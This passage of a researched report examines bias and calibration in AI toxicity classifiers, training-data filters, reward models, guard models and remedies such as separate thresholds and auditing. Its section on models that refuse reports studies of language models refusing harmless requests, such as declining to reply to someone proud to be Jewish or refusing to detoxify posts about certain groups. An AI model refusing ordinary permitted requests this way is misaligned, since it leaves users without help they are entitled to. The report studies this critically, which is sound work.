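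The study does not establish that safety training caused the better results, because it compared models as people deploy them. Such models can differ in size, pretraining text and later training as well as in safety training. Making a model uncensored may also damage other abilities. Selvaganapathy and Nasim describe their comparison as one of "censorship-as-deployed" rather than of safety training alone. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to give the same personas and posts to matching versions of one model, trained with and without the safety examples.

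### What calibration measures

Platforms often want to know how sure a model is, so that they can act on confident verdicts and check the others. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Confidence here refers to the verdict, so a toxicity probability of 0.2 corresponds to a verdict of "harmless" with 80% confidence.

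*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) helped make expected calibration error (ECE) a standard measure. A researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = sum over all bins of (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × | accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin |

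For example, suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts. It is 95% confident in 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It is 65% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. Its ECE is:

0.6 × |0.75 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14

The best possible ECE is zero. An ECE of 0.14 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 14 percentage points on average, and here the classifier is overconfident in both bins.

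A low ECE can hide bias. Suppose that a classifier judges 100 comments, is 80% confident in every verdict and gets 80 right, so its ECE is zero. Twenty of the comments mention Muslims, and it gets only 8 of those right, compared with 72 of the other 80. On those 20, its confidence is 80% but its accuracy is 40%, so its ECE is 0.40. An auditor would have to calculate ECE separately for each group to notice this.

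Hu found a similar problem in the *Safety-Flag* tests, where models had to separate harmful items from harmless ones. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.13 to 0.37. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones. It wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, and the ECE implies that its average confidence across all the harmless items was close to 90%.

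ECE also requires a correct answer to compare with. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes an objection to using the majority label for this when annotators disagree. If six out of ten people call a joke toxic, the majority label is "toxic", and a classifier that is 99% sure of that label looks better on the joke than one that is 60% sure, although 60% describes people's views much more accurately.

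### Confidence scores that barely move

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence scores don't show which of its verdicts are doubtful. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model to state a percentage, by using the probability it gave to its answer, and by asking it several times with different prompts and counting how often the answers agreed. For each method, the scores stayed within a narrow range whether the dataset was easy or hard.

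LLaMA-2-7b, for example, usually stated a confidence of 70% to 80% on a difficult set of implicitly hateful and harmless posts. This was close to its accuracy, so its ECE was low, at 0.08. On ToxiGen, it was right about 92% of the time but its stated confidence was still too low, and the ECE rose to 0.18. Agreement between repeated answers was nearly always above 90%, which gave an ECE of 0.17 on the difficult set and 0.03 on ToxiGen. Both methods separated right answers from wrong ones better on ToxiGen, but the ECE rose for one and fell for the other. The ECE depended mostly on how close the model's accuracy was to the confidence that the method usually produced.

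The prompt may have caused some of this clustering. Its worked examples stated confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%, with an average of 73%, and the models may have copied them.

The researchers also measured how often a correct verdict had higher confidence than an incorrect one; guessing would score 0.5. Mixtral's stated confidence scored 0.50 on all three datasets, so it did not help identify errors. The probability a model assigned to its answer worked better, scoring from 0.64 to 0.96 across models and datasets. The paper concludes that all three methods fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, which seems too harsh for answer probabilities on the easier datasets.

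These older models were also oversensitive to group names. LLaMA-2 and Mixtral wrongly flagged many harmless posts that mentioned a group alongside a sensitive topic, such as a news headline about vandals targeting Black women's home in Maryland. GPT-3.5 balanced false positives and misses better, but its confidence scores also clustered.

Newer models vary widely in how well calibrated their stated confidence is. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) asked 14 current models for the probability that a comment was toxic. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.05, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.054. Claude Opus 5 had an ECE of 0.13, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, at 0.19. The test used only 56 comments, too few to rank the models reliably, but the best results suggest that calibration has improved since GPT-3.5.

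### Why a confidence cut-off can fail

A platform might send every verdict with less than 90% confidence to a human moderator and act automatically on the rest. If the model is overconfident, many of its mistakes never reach the moderator. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was highly confident in many of its false positives. If such mistakes are concentrated in comments about one group, human review will protect that group least.

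Clustered scores cause a different problem. If a model's confidence is always between 70% and 80%, a cut-off of 90% sends every comment to a moderator and a cut-off of 60% sends none. Scores can also cluster at the extremes. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025), small open models judged tweets while adopting political personas, and in 84% of cases the probability of "offensive" was above 0.95 or no higher than 0.05. A 95% cut-off would let most of these verdicts through without review. One of the models, Gemma 3 4B, leaned towards "offensive" in 2,621 of 3,564 cases, and it still did so with personas meant to play down offensiveness.

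Adjusting the confidence scores solves only part of the problem. Hu rescaled each model's scores with a single number, which cut ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its original value. The rescaling didn't change the verdicts or the order of the comments from least to most confident. A platform with a fixed confidence cut-off would therefore send a more sensible number of comments to review, but one that always reviewed the least-confident 10% would review the same comments as before. Reviewing the least-confident verdicts reduced errors among the rest for every model, but the size of the reduction varied widely.

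Yadav's tests of an inexpensive commercial model show how an inaccurate probability can send a comment down the wrong path. The expected cost of each automatic action depends on p, the probability that the comment is toxic:

cost of leaving the comment up = cost of missing abuse × p

cost of removing the comment = cost of a wrong removal × (1 − p)

Suppose that wrongly removing a comment or wrongly leaving it up carries a loss of 1, and human review carries a loss of 0.2. When the model put the probability of toxicity at about 0.97, the expected loss from removal appeared to be only 0.03, so the platform would remove the comment automatically. But on average, only 49% of human raters had called such comments toxic. At a probability of 0.49, the expected loss is 0.51 for removal and 0.49 for leaving the comment up, so the platform should send it to human review. Yadav acknowledges that treating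 the share of raters as a probability is a choice, because people who disagree about a comment may have different values.

Using the inexpensive model's confidence to find the comments people disagreed about most, such as sarcastic ones, worked no better than chance. Confidence was still the better of the two signals Yadav compared for reducing the harm from automatic decisions. A platform therefore has to decide whether moderators should see the most contested comments or the ones where an automatic mistake would do the most harm, because the same confidence score may not identify both.

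## Safety problems when the classifier filters, trains, grades or guards other models

AI companies also use toxicity classifiers to build and run other models. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a harmless blog post written in African American English (AAE) about a gay couple's wedding. The author could appeal if this happened on a social network, but inside an AI company the same error can affect a model in four ways without anyone noticing.

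| Use | Effect of the error | What researchers have measured | What they infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The post never reaches the model | Filtered models predict text by and about some groups less well | The same happens in today's largest models |
| Training | Similar answers earn a low score | Reward models make more mistakes on AAE | The finished model serves AAE speakers worse |
| Grading | A model that writes similar text looks more toxic | After heavy filtering, people reject most high toxicity scores | Developers pick worse models as a result |
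| Guarding | The system refuses similar requests | Some models often refuse harmless prompts about certain groups | The refusals share a cause with biased toxicity verdicts |

### Removing text before training

To filter training data, a developer uses the classifier to score each document in a huge collection of web text and deletes those above a threshold. A model trained on the remaining text learns less about whatever the classifier wrongly flags.

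Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and then trained copies on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents.

Filtering made the model less toxic. The researchers had each model continue harmless prompts, 25 times per prompt. The original model produced at least one continuation with a Perspective score above 0.5 for 44% of the prompts, compared with 17% for the most heavily filtered model. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic.

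But the filtered models became worse at predicting text about some groups, as measured by loss (a higher loss means worse next-word prediction). The original model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering increased the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, loss increased most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Tweets in AAE already had a higher loss than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

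This is causal evidence, because only the training text differed. However, the comparison model was trained on all the documents, so some of the uneven damage may come from training on much less text, regardless of which documents the filter removed.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that several techniques for making models less toxic did similar damage, leaving the models less useful when the input was in AAE or mentioned a minority group. Xu and colleagues traced the failures to misleading correlations in toxicity datasets, which the techniques had exploited.

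A small change in loss doesn't rule out a large bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that checks a finished model's output and discards what it flags. If the filter accepts every possible text of n tokens with a probability of at least a, then:

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(a) / n

Suppose a filter accepts only 1% of texts about women but accepts all other texts. For texts of 100 tokens, loss increases by at most −ln(0.01) / 100, or about 0.05 per token. This is small compared with the loss of 3.4 on the sentences about actors, even though the system would rarely produce text about women. The proof covers only output filters, but the researchers warn that filtering the training text raises similar concerns.

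### Filters in more recent use

Newer studies mostly measure what filters remove, without training a model on what remains. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 public training collections, including C4, which is available both with and without filtering by a block list of offensive words. The paper's counts imply that this filtering removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those an automatic detector labelled as AAE.

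The detector is unreliable. Annotators who spoke AAE found its features in fewer than half of the texts they checked, because many were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 37% therefore describes documents that the detector labeled as AAE, including some that are clearly not AAE.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automatic filters, including language, quality and toxicity filters, on web documents that the detector had labelled as either AAE or mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters rated the AAE documents as less worth keeping, on average. A developer could therefore remove the bias from a toxicity filter and still lose AAE text to a language or quality filter.

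Some of the AAE text that the block list removed was harmful. Of the AAE texts that remained in C4 after the block list was applied, the annotators considered 29% inappropriate for a model to generate and 25% stereotypical. Both shares were higher without the block list. These percentages are rough because the annotators barely agreed with one another on either question.

Filters can also remove more text about women than about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, identified people named in samples of web text, looked up their gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter would delete. The table shows the results for people from Western countries.

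| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed |
|---|---|---|
| List of mainly sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| List of slurs (Hatebase) | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% |

Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the pages' subject matter, and a developer who wants to exclude pornography may accept these removals. They still matter for what the model learns about women, because the men's occupations changed little after filtering.

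Perspective's gap is close to zero here because the threshold was 0.8, which removed only about one mention in a thousand. DeepMind's strictest filter used a threshold of 0.05. The damage measured in 2021 therefore reflects aggressive filtering, and a developer who removes only the highest-scoring text would probably cause much less.

It is hard to know which of these cases resembles current practice. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones disclose less about filtering. They list Claude and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose reports mention no filter for harmful text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that developers who did use toxicity classifiers often chose proprietary ones that outsiders could not inspect.

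Filtering may also weaken future classifiers, because a model trained on less abusive text seems to be slightly worse at recognising abuse. Welbl and colleagues trained a small toxicity classifier on the internal representations of each language model. The classifier's F1 score was 0.78 with the original model and 0.73 with the model trained on the most heavily filtered data.

### Scoring answers during training

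After pretraining, many developers use a reward model to score another model's answers, and train that model to give answers that score highly. Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually score helpfulness and safety together, so toxicity is only part of what they measure.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against AAE. They started with 1,843 prompts from a public test set, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. A reward model is right when it gives the preferred answer the higher score. The researchers then converted the prompts and answers into AAE with rules that changed grammar and spelling but were meant to preserve meaning.

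All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions. Average accuracy fell by 4 percentage points, from about 78% on the original text to about 74%. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 points and was statistically significant for 12 models.

Some of these mistakes concern safety. One reward model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another model made the opposite error. For a question about putting down a sick dog, it preferred a sympathetic answer, but it preferred a refusal once the answers were in AAE.

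All 17 models also scored the standard English version of an answer higher than the AAE version, with moderate to large differences. But this result did not hold for 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, most of them tweets. On these pairs, six models significantly favoured standard English, nine favoured AAE, and two showed no clear preference.

One explanation is that the reward models penalised clumsy conversions. In an earlier test, AAE speakers had rated the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written pairs are also a poor test, because they were not answers to prompts. The drop in accuracy was measured only on converted text, so the test needs repeating with prompts and answers written by AAE speakers.

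Even if the preference for standard English answers is real, it might not be a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The lower accuracy is harder to excuse, because a missing "is" doesn't make it acceptable to reveal someone's PIN.

This study did not train a model on the scores, so the effect on a finished model is an inference. Okpala and Cheng showed that classifiers trained on a language model's labels were biased against AAE, but a reward model influences training less directly. To test the effect, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a standard reward model and one with a reward model corrected for bias against AAE, and have AAE speakers rate the answers.

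### Grading models with the tool that filtered their data

Developers often measure a model's toxicity by having it write thousands of texts and scoring them with a classifier. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter training data in another 29.

Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers used Perspective's scores to label new datasets, trained models on those datasets, and then graded the models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. One such benchmark is RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of 100,000 sentence openings for a model to complete. Perspective labelled the openings and also scores the completions.

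An invented example shows how the loop can reward an error. Two models write 1,000 texts each, and 10 of each model's texts are toxic. Model A learned from heavily filtered data and never mentions gay people. Model B mentions them in 100 harmless texts, and the grader wrongly flags 20 of these. If the grader also catches all the toxic texts, it reports a toxicity rate of 1% for model A and 3% for model B. A developer would choose model A, although the two are equally toxic and model A never writes about gay people.

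Welbl and colleagues filtered and graded with Perspective but also collected human ratings, which let them measure part of this problem. After they applied strong measures against toxicity, most outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives according to the raters. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further at that point might have meant removing more harmless text about gay people.

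Perspective also exaggerated a difference between dialects. When tweets served as prompts, the most heavily filtered model produced at least one high-scoring continuation for 22% of AAE tweets and 14% of white-aligned ones. Human raters judged 100 samples for each dialect and gave average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error.

Abuse that the classifier misses can pass through the same loop. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would keep a page containing the Hindi word, and a model that learned to repeat it would still get a good grade.

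The grades also changed when Jigsaw updated Perspective. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that rescoring the same RealToxicityPrompts text in February 2023 lowered its average toxicity score by 34%. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark. A new model could therefore look safer than an old one only because it was graded later. Once Perspective closes, researchers will be able to repeat such comparisons only on the 5.9 million texts whose scores Hartmann and colleagues have saved.

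The wider claim that the loop amplified bias across the field is less certain. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on qualitative evidence. They put each paper in a single category, so their counts can't show how often the same tool both filtered a model's data and graded the result. They also didn't measure how much bias each pass through the loop added.

### Guard models and the text that filters remove

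Once a model is in use, a guard model may check what users type and what the model writes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four training-data filters and three guard models on the same web sentences. The table shows how often one of the filters and each guard model flagged sentences mentioning each group. It covers only sentences that at least one filter had flagged.

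| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mainly sexual words (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The gaps are in the same direction in all four systems, although three different organisations built the guard models. But nobody checked how many of these sentences were harmful, so the percentages aren't false positive rates. The gap was largest for sentences that mentioned Central Americans. Llama Guard 3 flagged 96% of them and the word list flagged 99%, which means that almost all of them contained a listed word. They may come from a narrow set of adult pages, in which case they are weak evidence of how a guard model treats an ordinary sentence about Guatemala.

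Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. These figures probably overstate the error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also had to weigh the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, which is different from judging whether it is toxic. Even so, some of the flagged sentences they would have kept were harmless, including one about a drag queen in a film.

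### Models that refuse

Models can also refuse requests without a separate guard. A model may classify a text as harmless and still decline to discuss it, so a refusal is not a toxicity verdict. For the user, though, such a refusal has much the same result as a false positive from a guard.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models in May 2026, most of them released between 2023 and early 2025. The audit measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones. The table shows five models' results on OR-Bench, a set made up mostly of harmless requests that sound risky.

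| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all the models, how often a model refused was almost unrelated to how often it gave harmful answers (r = −0.03). Airavata refused the most and still gave many harmful answers, so frequent refusals don't prove that a model is safe. Qwen did well on both measures, which shows that safety doesn't require frequent refusals.

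Some refusals depended on the group mentioned. On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of all harmless prompts, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

The paper also concludes that models across all the families it tested fail to block attacks on disabled people, but its results show a serious gap in only one model, Airavata. It gave harmful answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. No other model had a clearly higher rate for disability than for every other group. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, had its lowest rate for mental disability (0.05%) and its highest for Jewish people (0.59%).

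The measurements of harmful answers are also uncertain. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, which agreed closely on which answers were refusals but much less on which were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. One of the researchers then checked 50 cases on which the judges had supposedly disagreed, and reports agreeing with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. Those figures can't both be right, because the researcher could agree with only one judge in each case.

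### Refusing to remove the hate

A model can refuse even a request meant to reduce abuse. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B, to remove the toxicity from posts while keeping their meaning. A moderator might use such a tool to remove the insults from a post but keep its political point. The refusal rate ranged from 2.7% for Qwen 3 30B on one dataset to 32.5% for Mixtral on another. These rates also count as refusals any rewrites to which the model added a moral lecture.

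To find out which targets produced the most refusals, the researchers calculated:

bias ratio of a category = its share of the refused posts / its share of all the posts

A ratio above 1 means that posts about the category were overrepresented among the refusals. Averaged over the nine models, the ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology, 0.99 for disability and 0.81 for gender and sex.

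The refused posts also had higher toxicity scores on average. If posts about nationality were more hostile than the rest, that could explain part of the ratio, which was not adjusted for toxicity. A fairer test would compare posts that differ only in the group they target. Swear words were a weaker trigger for refusals. In HateXplain, which had the most refusals, only about a fifth of the refused posts contained one.

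Refusals varied widely between languages. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Im and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini refused so few Chinese posts because it failed to recognise harmful text. A model that refuses less in one language may therefore protect people less in that language.

People who want to spread abuse can exploit predictable blind spots and sensitivity to rewording, a weakness that Nogara and colleagues note in Perspective.

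### Whether the errors build up

No study has followed one error from the filter through training to the finished system. The error's effect would depend partly on whether the classifiers at each stage make the same mistakes. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged, yet both filters removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. A developer who switches filters may therefore change which sentences are removed without changing which group loses a larger share of its mentions.

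If a flag from either one is enough, two different classifiers catch more abuse than one but also wrongly flag more harmless text. If each misses 20% of abuse and wrongly flags 10% of harmless text about a group, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4% of the abuse but wrongly flag 19% of the harmless text. Two copies of the same classifier would still miss 20% and wrongly flag 10%, and comparing their outputs would not reveal these mistakes.

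To measure the effect of bias across the whole chain, researchers would need to build two versions of a model, one using a biased classifier and the other a corrected one. In each version, the classifier would filter the data, label examples for the reward model and guard the finished system. People from the affected groups would then have to grade both versions, because a classifier used as the grader could hide the errors the experiment is meant to measure.

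## What reduces the bias and what each remedy costs

Making a classifier flag less text cuts its false positives but also lets more abuse through. A better remedy would help the classifier distinguish harmless text from toxic text. Many remedies do some of both, so a drop in false positives is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how much abuse the classifier now misses.

In an invented example, eight comments mention gay people, and a platform flags every comment that scores at least 0.7.

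| | Original scores | Every score lowered by 0.15 | Better separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four harmless comments | 0.80, 0.72, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.57, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 |
| Four toxic comments | 0.95, 0.84, 0.78, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.69, 0.63, 0.45 | 0.95, 0.86, 0.80, 0.66 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxic comments missed | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

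Lowering every score removes both false positives, but the classifier now misses three toxic comments instead of one. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would have the same effect. The AUC doesn't change because the comments stay in the same order, with one harmless comment (0.80) still above a toxic one (0.78). In the last column, the order has improved, so the false positives disappear without any extra misses.

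### Changing the training data

Balancing the training data is meant to improve separation. In Dixon and colleagues' small network, it cut the gaps between identity terms by 29% with almost no loss of accuracy. A related method adds counterfactual data, which are copies of each training sentence with a different group's name and the same label, so that the name no longer predicts the label.

Both methods work best on text that resembles the added examples. OpenAI's endpoint, for example, handled templates like those in its training data well but still made many errors on real comments about non-Christian religions. Changing the training can also introduce new errors, as when Surana's reweighting gave some harmless comments extreme scores.

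Swapping group names can also create wrong labels. For example, "Black power" becomes "white power", a white supremacist slogan. If the copy keeps the label "harmless", the classifier learns to treat the slogan as harmless. Someone has to check the copies, which removes much of the saving from generating them automatically. Only the developer can retrain a closed model, so most customers of a moderation endpoint can't use either method.

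### Separate thresholds

A platform that can't retrain a classifier can still use a different threshold for each group. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 12% of the 9,000 harmless comments that mention group A, compared with 4% of other harmless comments, and catches 90% of the 1,000 toxic comments that mention the group. A higher threshold for comments that mention group A might lower their false positive rate to 4%, but also lower the share of toxic comments caught to 70%. The platform would wrongly flag 720 fewer comments but miss 200 more toxic ones that mention the group the change was meant to help.

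Separate thresholds also require the platform to detect which group a comment mentions. Coded abuse often names no group, so it would get the ordinary threshold. A comment that mentions two groups has two possible thresholds. Abusers who discover that one group's threshold is lenient could add that group's name to their posts.

A platform can set a different toxicity threshold for each community without guessing any individual's identity. A forum for gay users could have a higher threshold than a general news site, because slurs are mostly harmless when in-group members use them. But the higher threshold would also apply to outsiders who came to the forum to abuse people, and the platform would need to reset all its thresholds whenever the classifier's scores changed.

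### Clearer rules

Rewriting a policy prompt takes little work, but the results are hard to predict. Chance and Chang's longer instructions about reclaimed slurs helped some systems and hurt others. In Okpala and Cheng's tests, mentioning African American English (AAE) increased the bias against it.

An apparent gain can come partly from greater leniency, as it did with ShieldGemma's amended policy, so a platform should test each new wording on both harmless and abusive posts about the groups it affects. Longer rules also take more computing power to process.

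### Reference material written by a community

Clear rules don't help if the model lacks the knowledge of why a remark is hurtful. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that knowledge for two minorities in Bangladesh, Hindus and the Indigenous Chakma. Over about a month, 22 community members shared posts they found insensitive and explained why, drawing on scripture, documents about Indigenous rights and their own experience. They looked especially for posts that the majority or a platform had dismissed as unproblematic. This produced 132 examples with explanations.

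Mod-Guide stores the collection in a searchable database. For each new post, it finds the two most similar passages and gives them to GPT-4 along with the post, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Community members can correct or add entries without retraining GPT-4.

In one test post, the writer told people who wanted the army to leave the hills, where many Indigenous people live, that they didn't know much. GPT-4 alone found nothing hurtful or insensitive in the post, but when given the community's material, it called the post dismissive and suggested more respectful wording. An expert from the Indigenous community considered the second answer more accurate. In another post, the system objected to an offensive term for ethnic minorities but missed a vulgar insult aimed at Indigenous women.

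In a small evaluation, two experts, one from each community, checked the answers to ten posts. Another 15 people chose which of five moderator roles, such as teacher and judge, gave the most useful answer. Their preferences differed between the ethnic majority and minority (p = 0.01) but not between religions. This test compared the roles, so it doesn't show that users preferred answers based on the community's material.

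A more serious problem is that Das and colleagues took the test posts from the same collection that Mod-Guide searches, so the search could return the explanation for the very post GPT-4 was judging. The collection also contains no harmless posts, so the study can't show whether false positives increased. They might have, because a Hindu's post about schools of Hinduism that reject idols could retrieve an entry about hostile remarks on idol worship. A stronger test would hold back some of the examples for testing and add harmless posts on the same subjects.

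Mod-Guide is still a promising design, especially for catching the implicit hate that models miss because they lack local knowledge. Its main drawback is that community members have to spend time keeping the collection current as slang and politics change.

### Combining models

A platform can run several models and flag a comment only if most of them call it toxic. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of abuse and wrongly flags 10% of harmless text, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote gives:

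missed abuse = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

harmless text flagged = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 3%

Taking a majority vote among several models lowers the rates of both false positives and false negatives, which changing the threshold cannot do. But voting makes errors more common on the kinds of posts that each model usually gets wrong. In Dorn and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged roughly 80% of the harmless posts that contained slurs. A majority vote of three independent models with that error rate would wrongly flag about 90%.

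A vote among several models would probably keep the bias against African American English, because models don't make independent mistakes. Nearly all the models that Törnberg tested shared this bias. Voting would also cost several times as much as running one model.

### Keeping disagreement in the labels

If six of ten annotators call a joke toxic, the usual training label is "toxic". A developer could instead train the classifier to predict the 60%. The platform could then remove posts that nearly everyone finds toxic and treat contested ones differently. This would address the overconfidence that Yadav found about contested comments.

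The method needs many labels per comment. With nine annotators, a measured share of two thirds could be off by 30 percentage points. The average can also hide who disagreed. If the four people who found the joke harmless were the only Black annotators, a prediction of 60% would mostly reflect the other annotators' view.

A developer could predict each group's answer separately, but someone would then have to decide which group's answer to use. Choosing a group might not settle the label either, since members of the same group often disagree.

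### Sending uncertain cases to people

In Hu's tests, sending the lowest-confidence verdicts to moderators reduced errors among the remaining verdicts, but this can't catch high-confidence false positives. A platform could also send moderators a random sample of high-confidence verdicts, with extra samples from groups for which the classifier is known to perform poorly.

Moderators are expensive and harder to find for some languages than for others. They also have their own biases, and one who sees a post in an unfamiliar dialect without its context may confirm the classifier's mistake.

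### Auditing a closed system with fewer queries

Outsiders need a way to check whether a company's remedy worked, but they usually can't see inside the system, and sending it thousands of comments costs money. *Audit Me If You Can* introduces Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), which reduces the number of queries needed to estimate the gap between a system's AUCs for dominant and marginalised groups.

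The auditor starts with a large pool of comments that already have toxicity labels and group tags, and then follows four steps:

1. Send the closed system a small starting set that covers every group and label.
2. Train two small BERT models as stand-ins for the system. Both must match the scores received so far to within a set tolerance. One makes the gap across the pool as large as those scores allow, and the other makes it as small as possible.
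3. Use the two gaps as upper and lower bounds on the real one.
4. Send the system the comments on which the stand-ins disagree most, then retrain them on the new scores and repeat.

For example, the bounds might start at 0.08 and 0.20, which gives an estimate of 0.14, plus or minus 0.06. Comments that both stand-ins score alike would barely change the bounds, but those they score differently rule out more possibilities and might narrow the bounds to 0.12 and 0.16. The auditor stops when the margin is small enough and reports the midpoint.

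The table shows the average number of queries needed to bring the error below a target. Ordinary sampling here means random sampling balanced across groups.

| System audited | Target error | BAFA | Stand-ins, but no choice of queries | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech model | 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech model | 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
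| GPT-4.1-mini, biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

At the stricter target, BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than ordinary sampling on the hate speech model and five times fewer on GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the reduction came from the stand-ins, which cut the queries from 5,956 to 457 before the auditor chose any strategically. The figure of 41 is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for ordinary sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

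Neither test involved a commercial toxicity classifier. The hate speech test used a small model that the researchers had deliberately biased by reversing labels on comments about marginalised groups, which produced a large gap of about 0.14. The other test used GPT-4.1-mini to predict people's occupations from short biographies, and the gap between men and women was only 0.02 to 0.045.

The researchers also knew the true gap, so they could see when the error had fallen below the target, but a real auditor has to rely on the bounds. The bounds contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the hate speech model but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs much more from the BERT stand-ins. For such systems, *Audit Me If You Can* recommends treating the bounds as a working guide rather than a guarantee.

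BAFA reduces the number of queries an audit needs but not the number of labels, since the pools contained about 50,000 texts. Repeatedly retraining the stand-ins also takes a lot of computing time, a drawback for the charities and journalists the method is meant for. Measuring the gap between AUCs can also miss the false positives that a group suffers when all its comments score too high. The researchers suggest adapting the method to false positive rates, which would make it much more useful to people whose posts are being removed.

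### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta (2026) said it would deploy more advanced AI for moderation across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. Meta has since begun to deploy them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

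Meta reported these results from early tests:

- The systems found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- The systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

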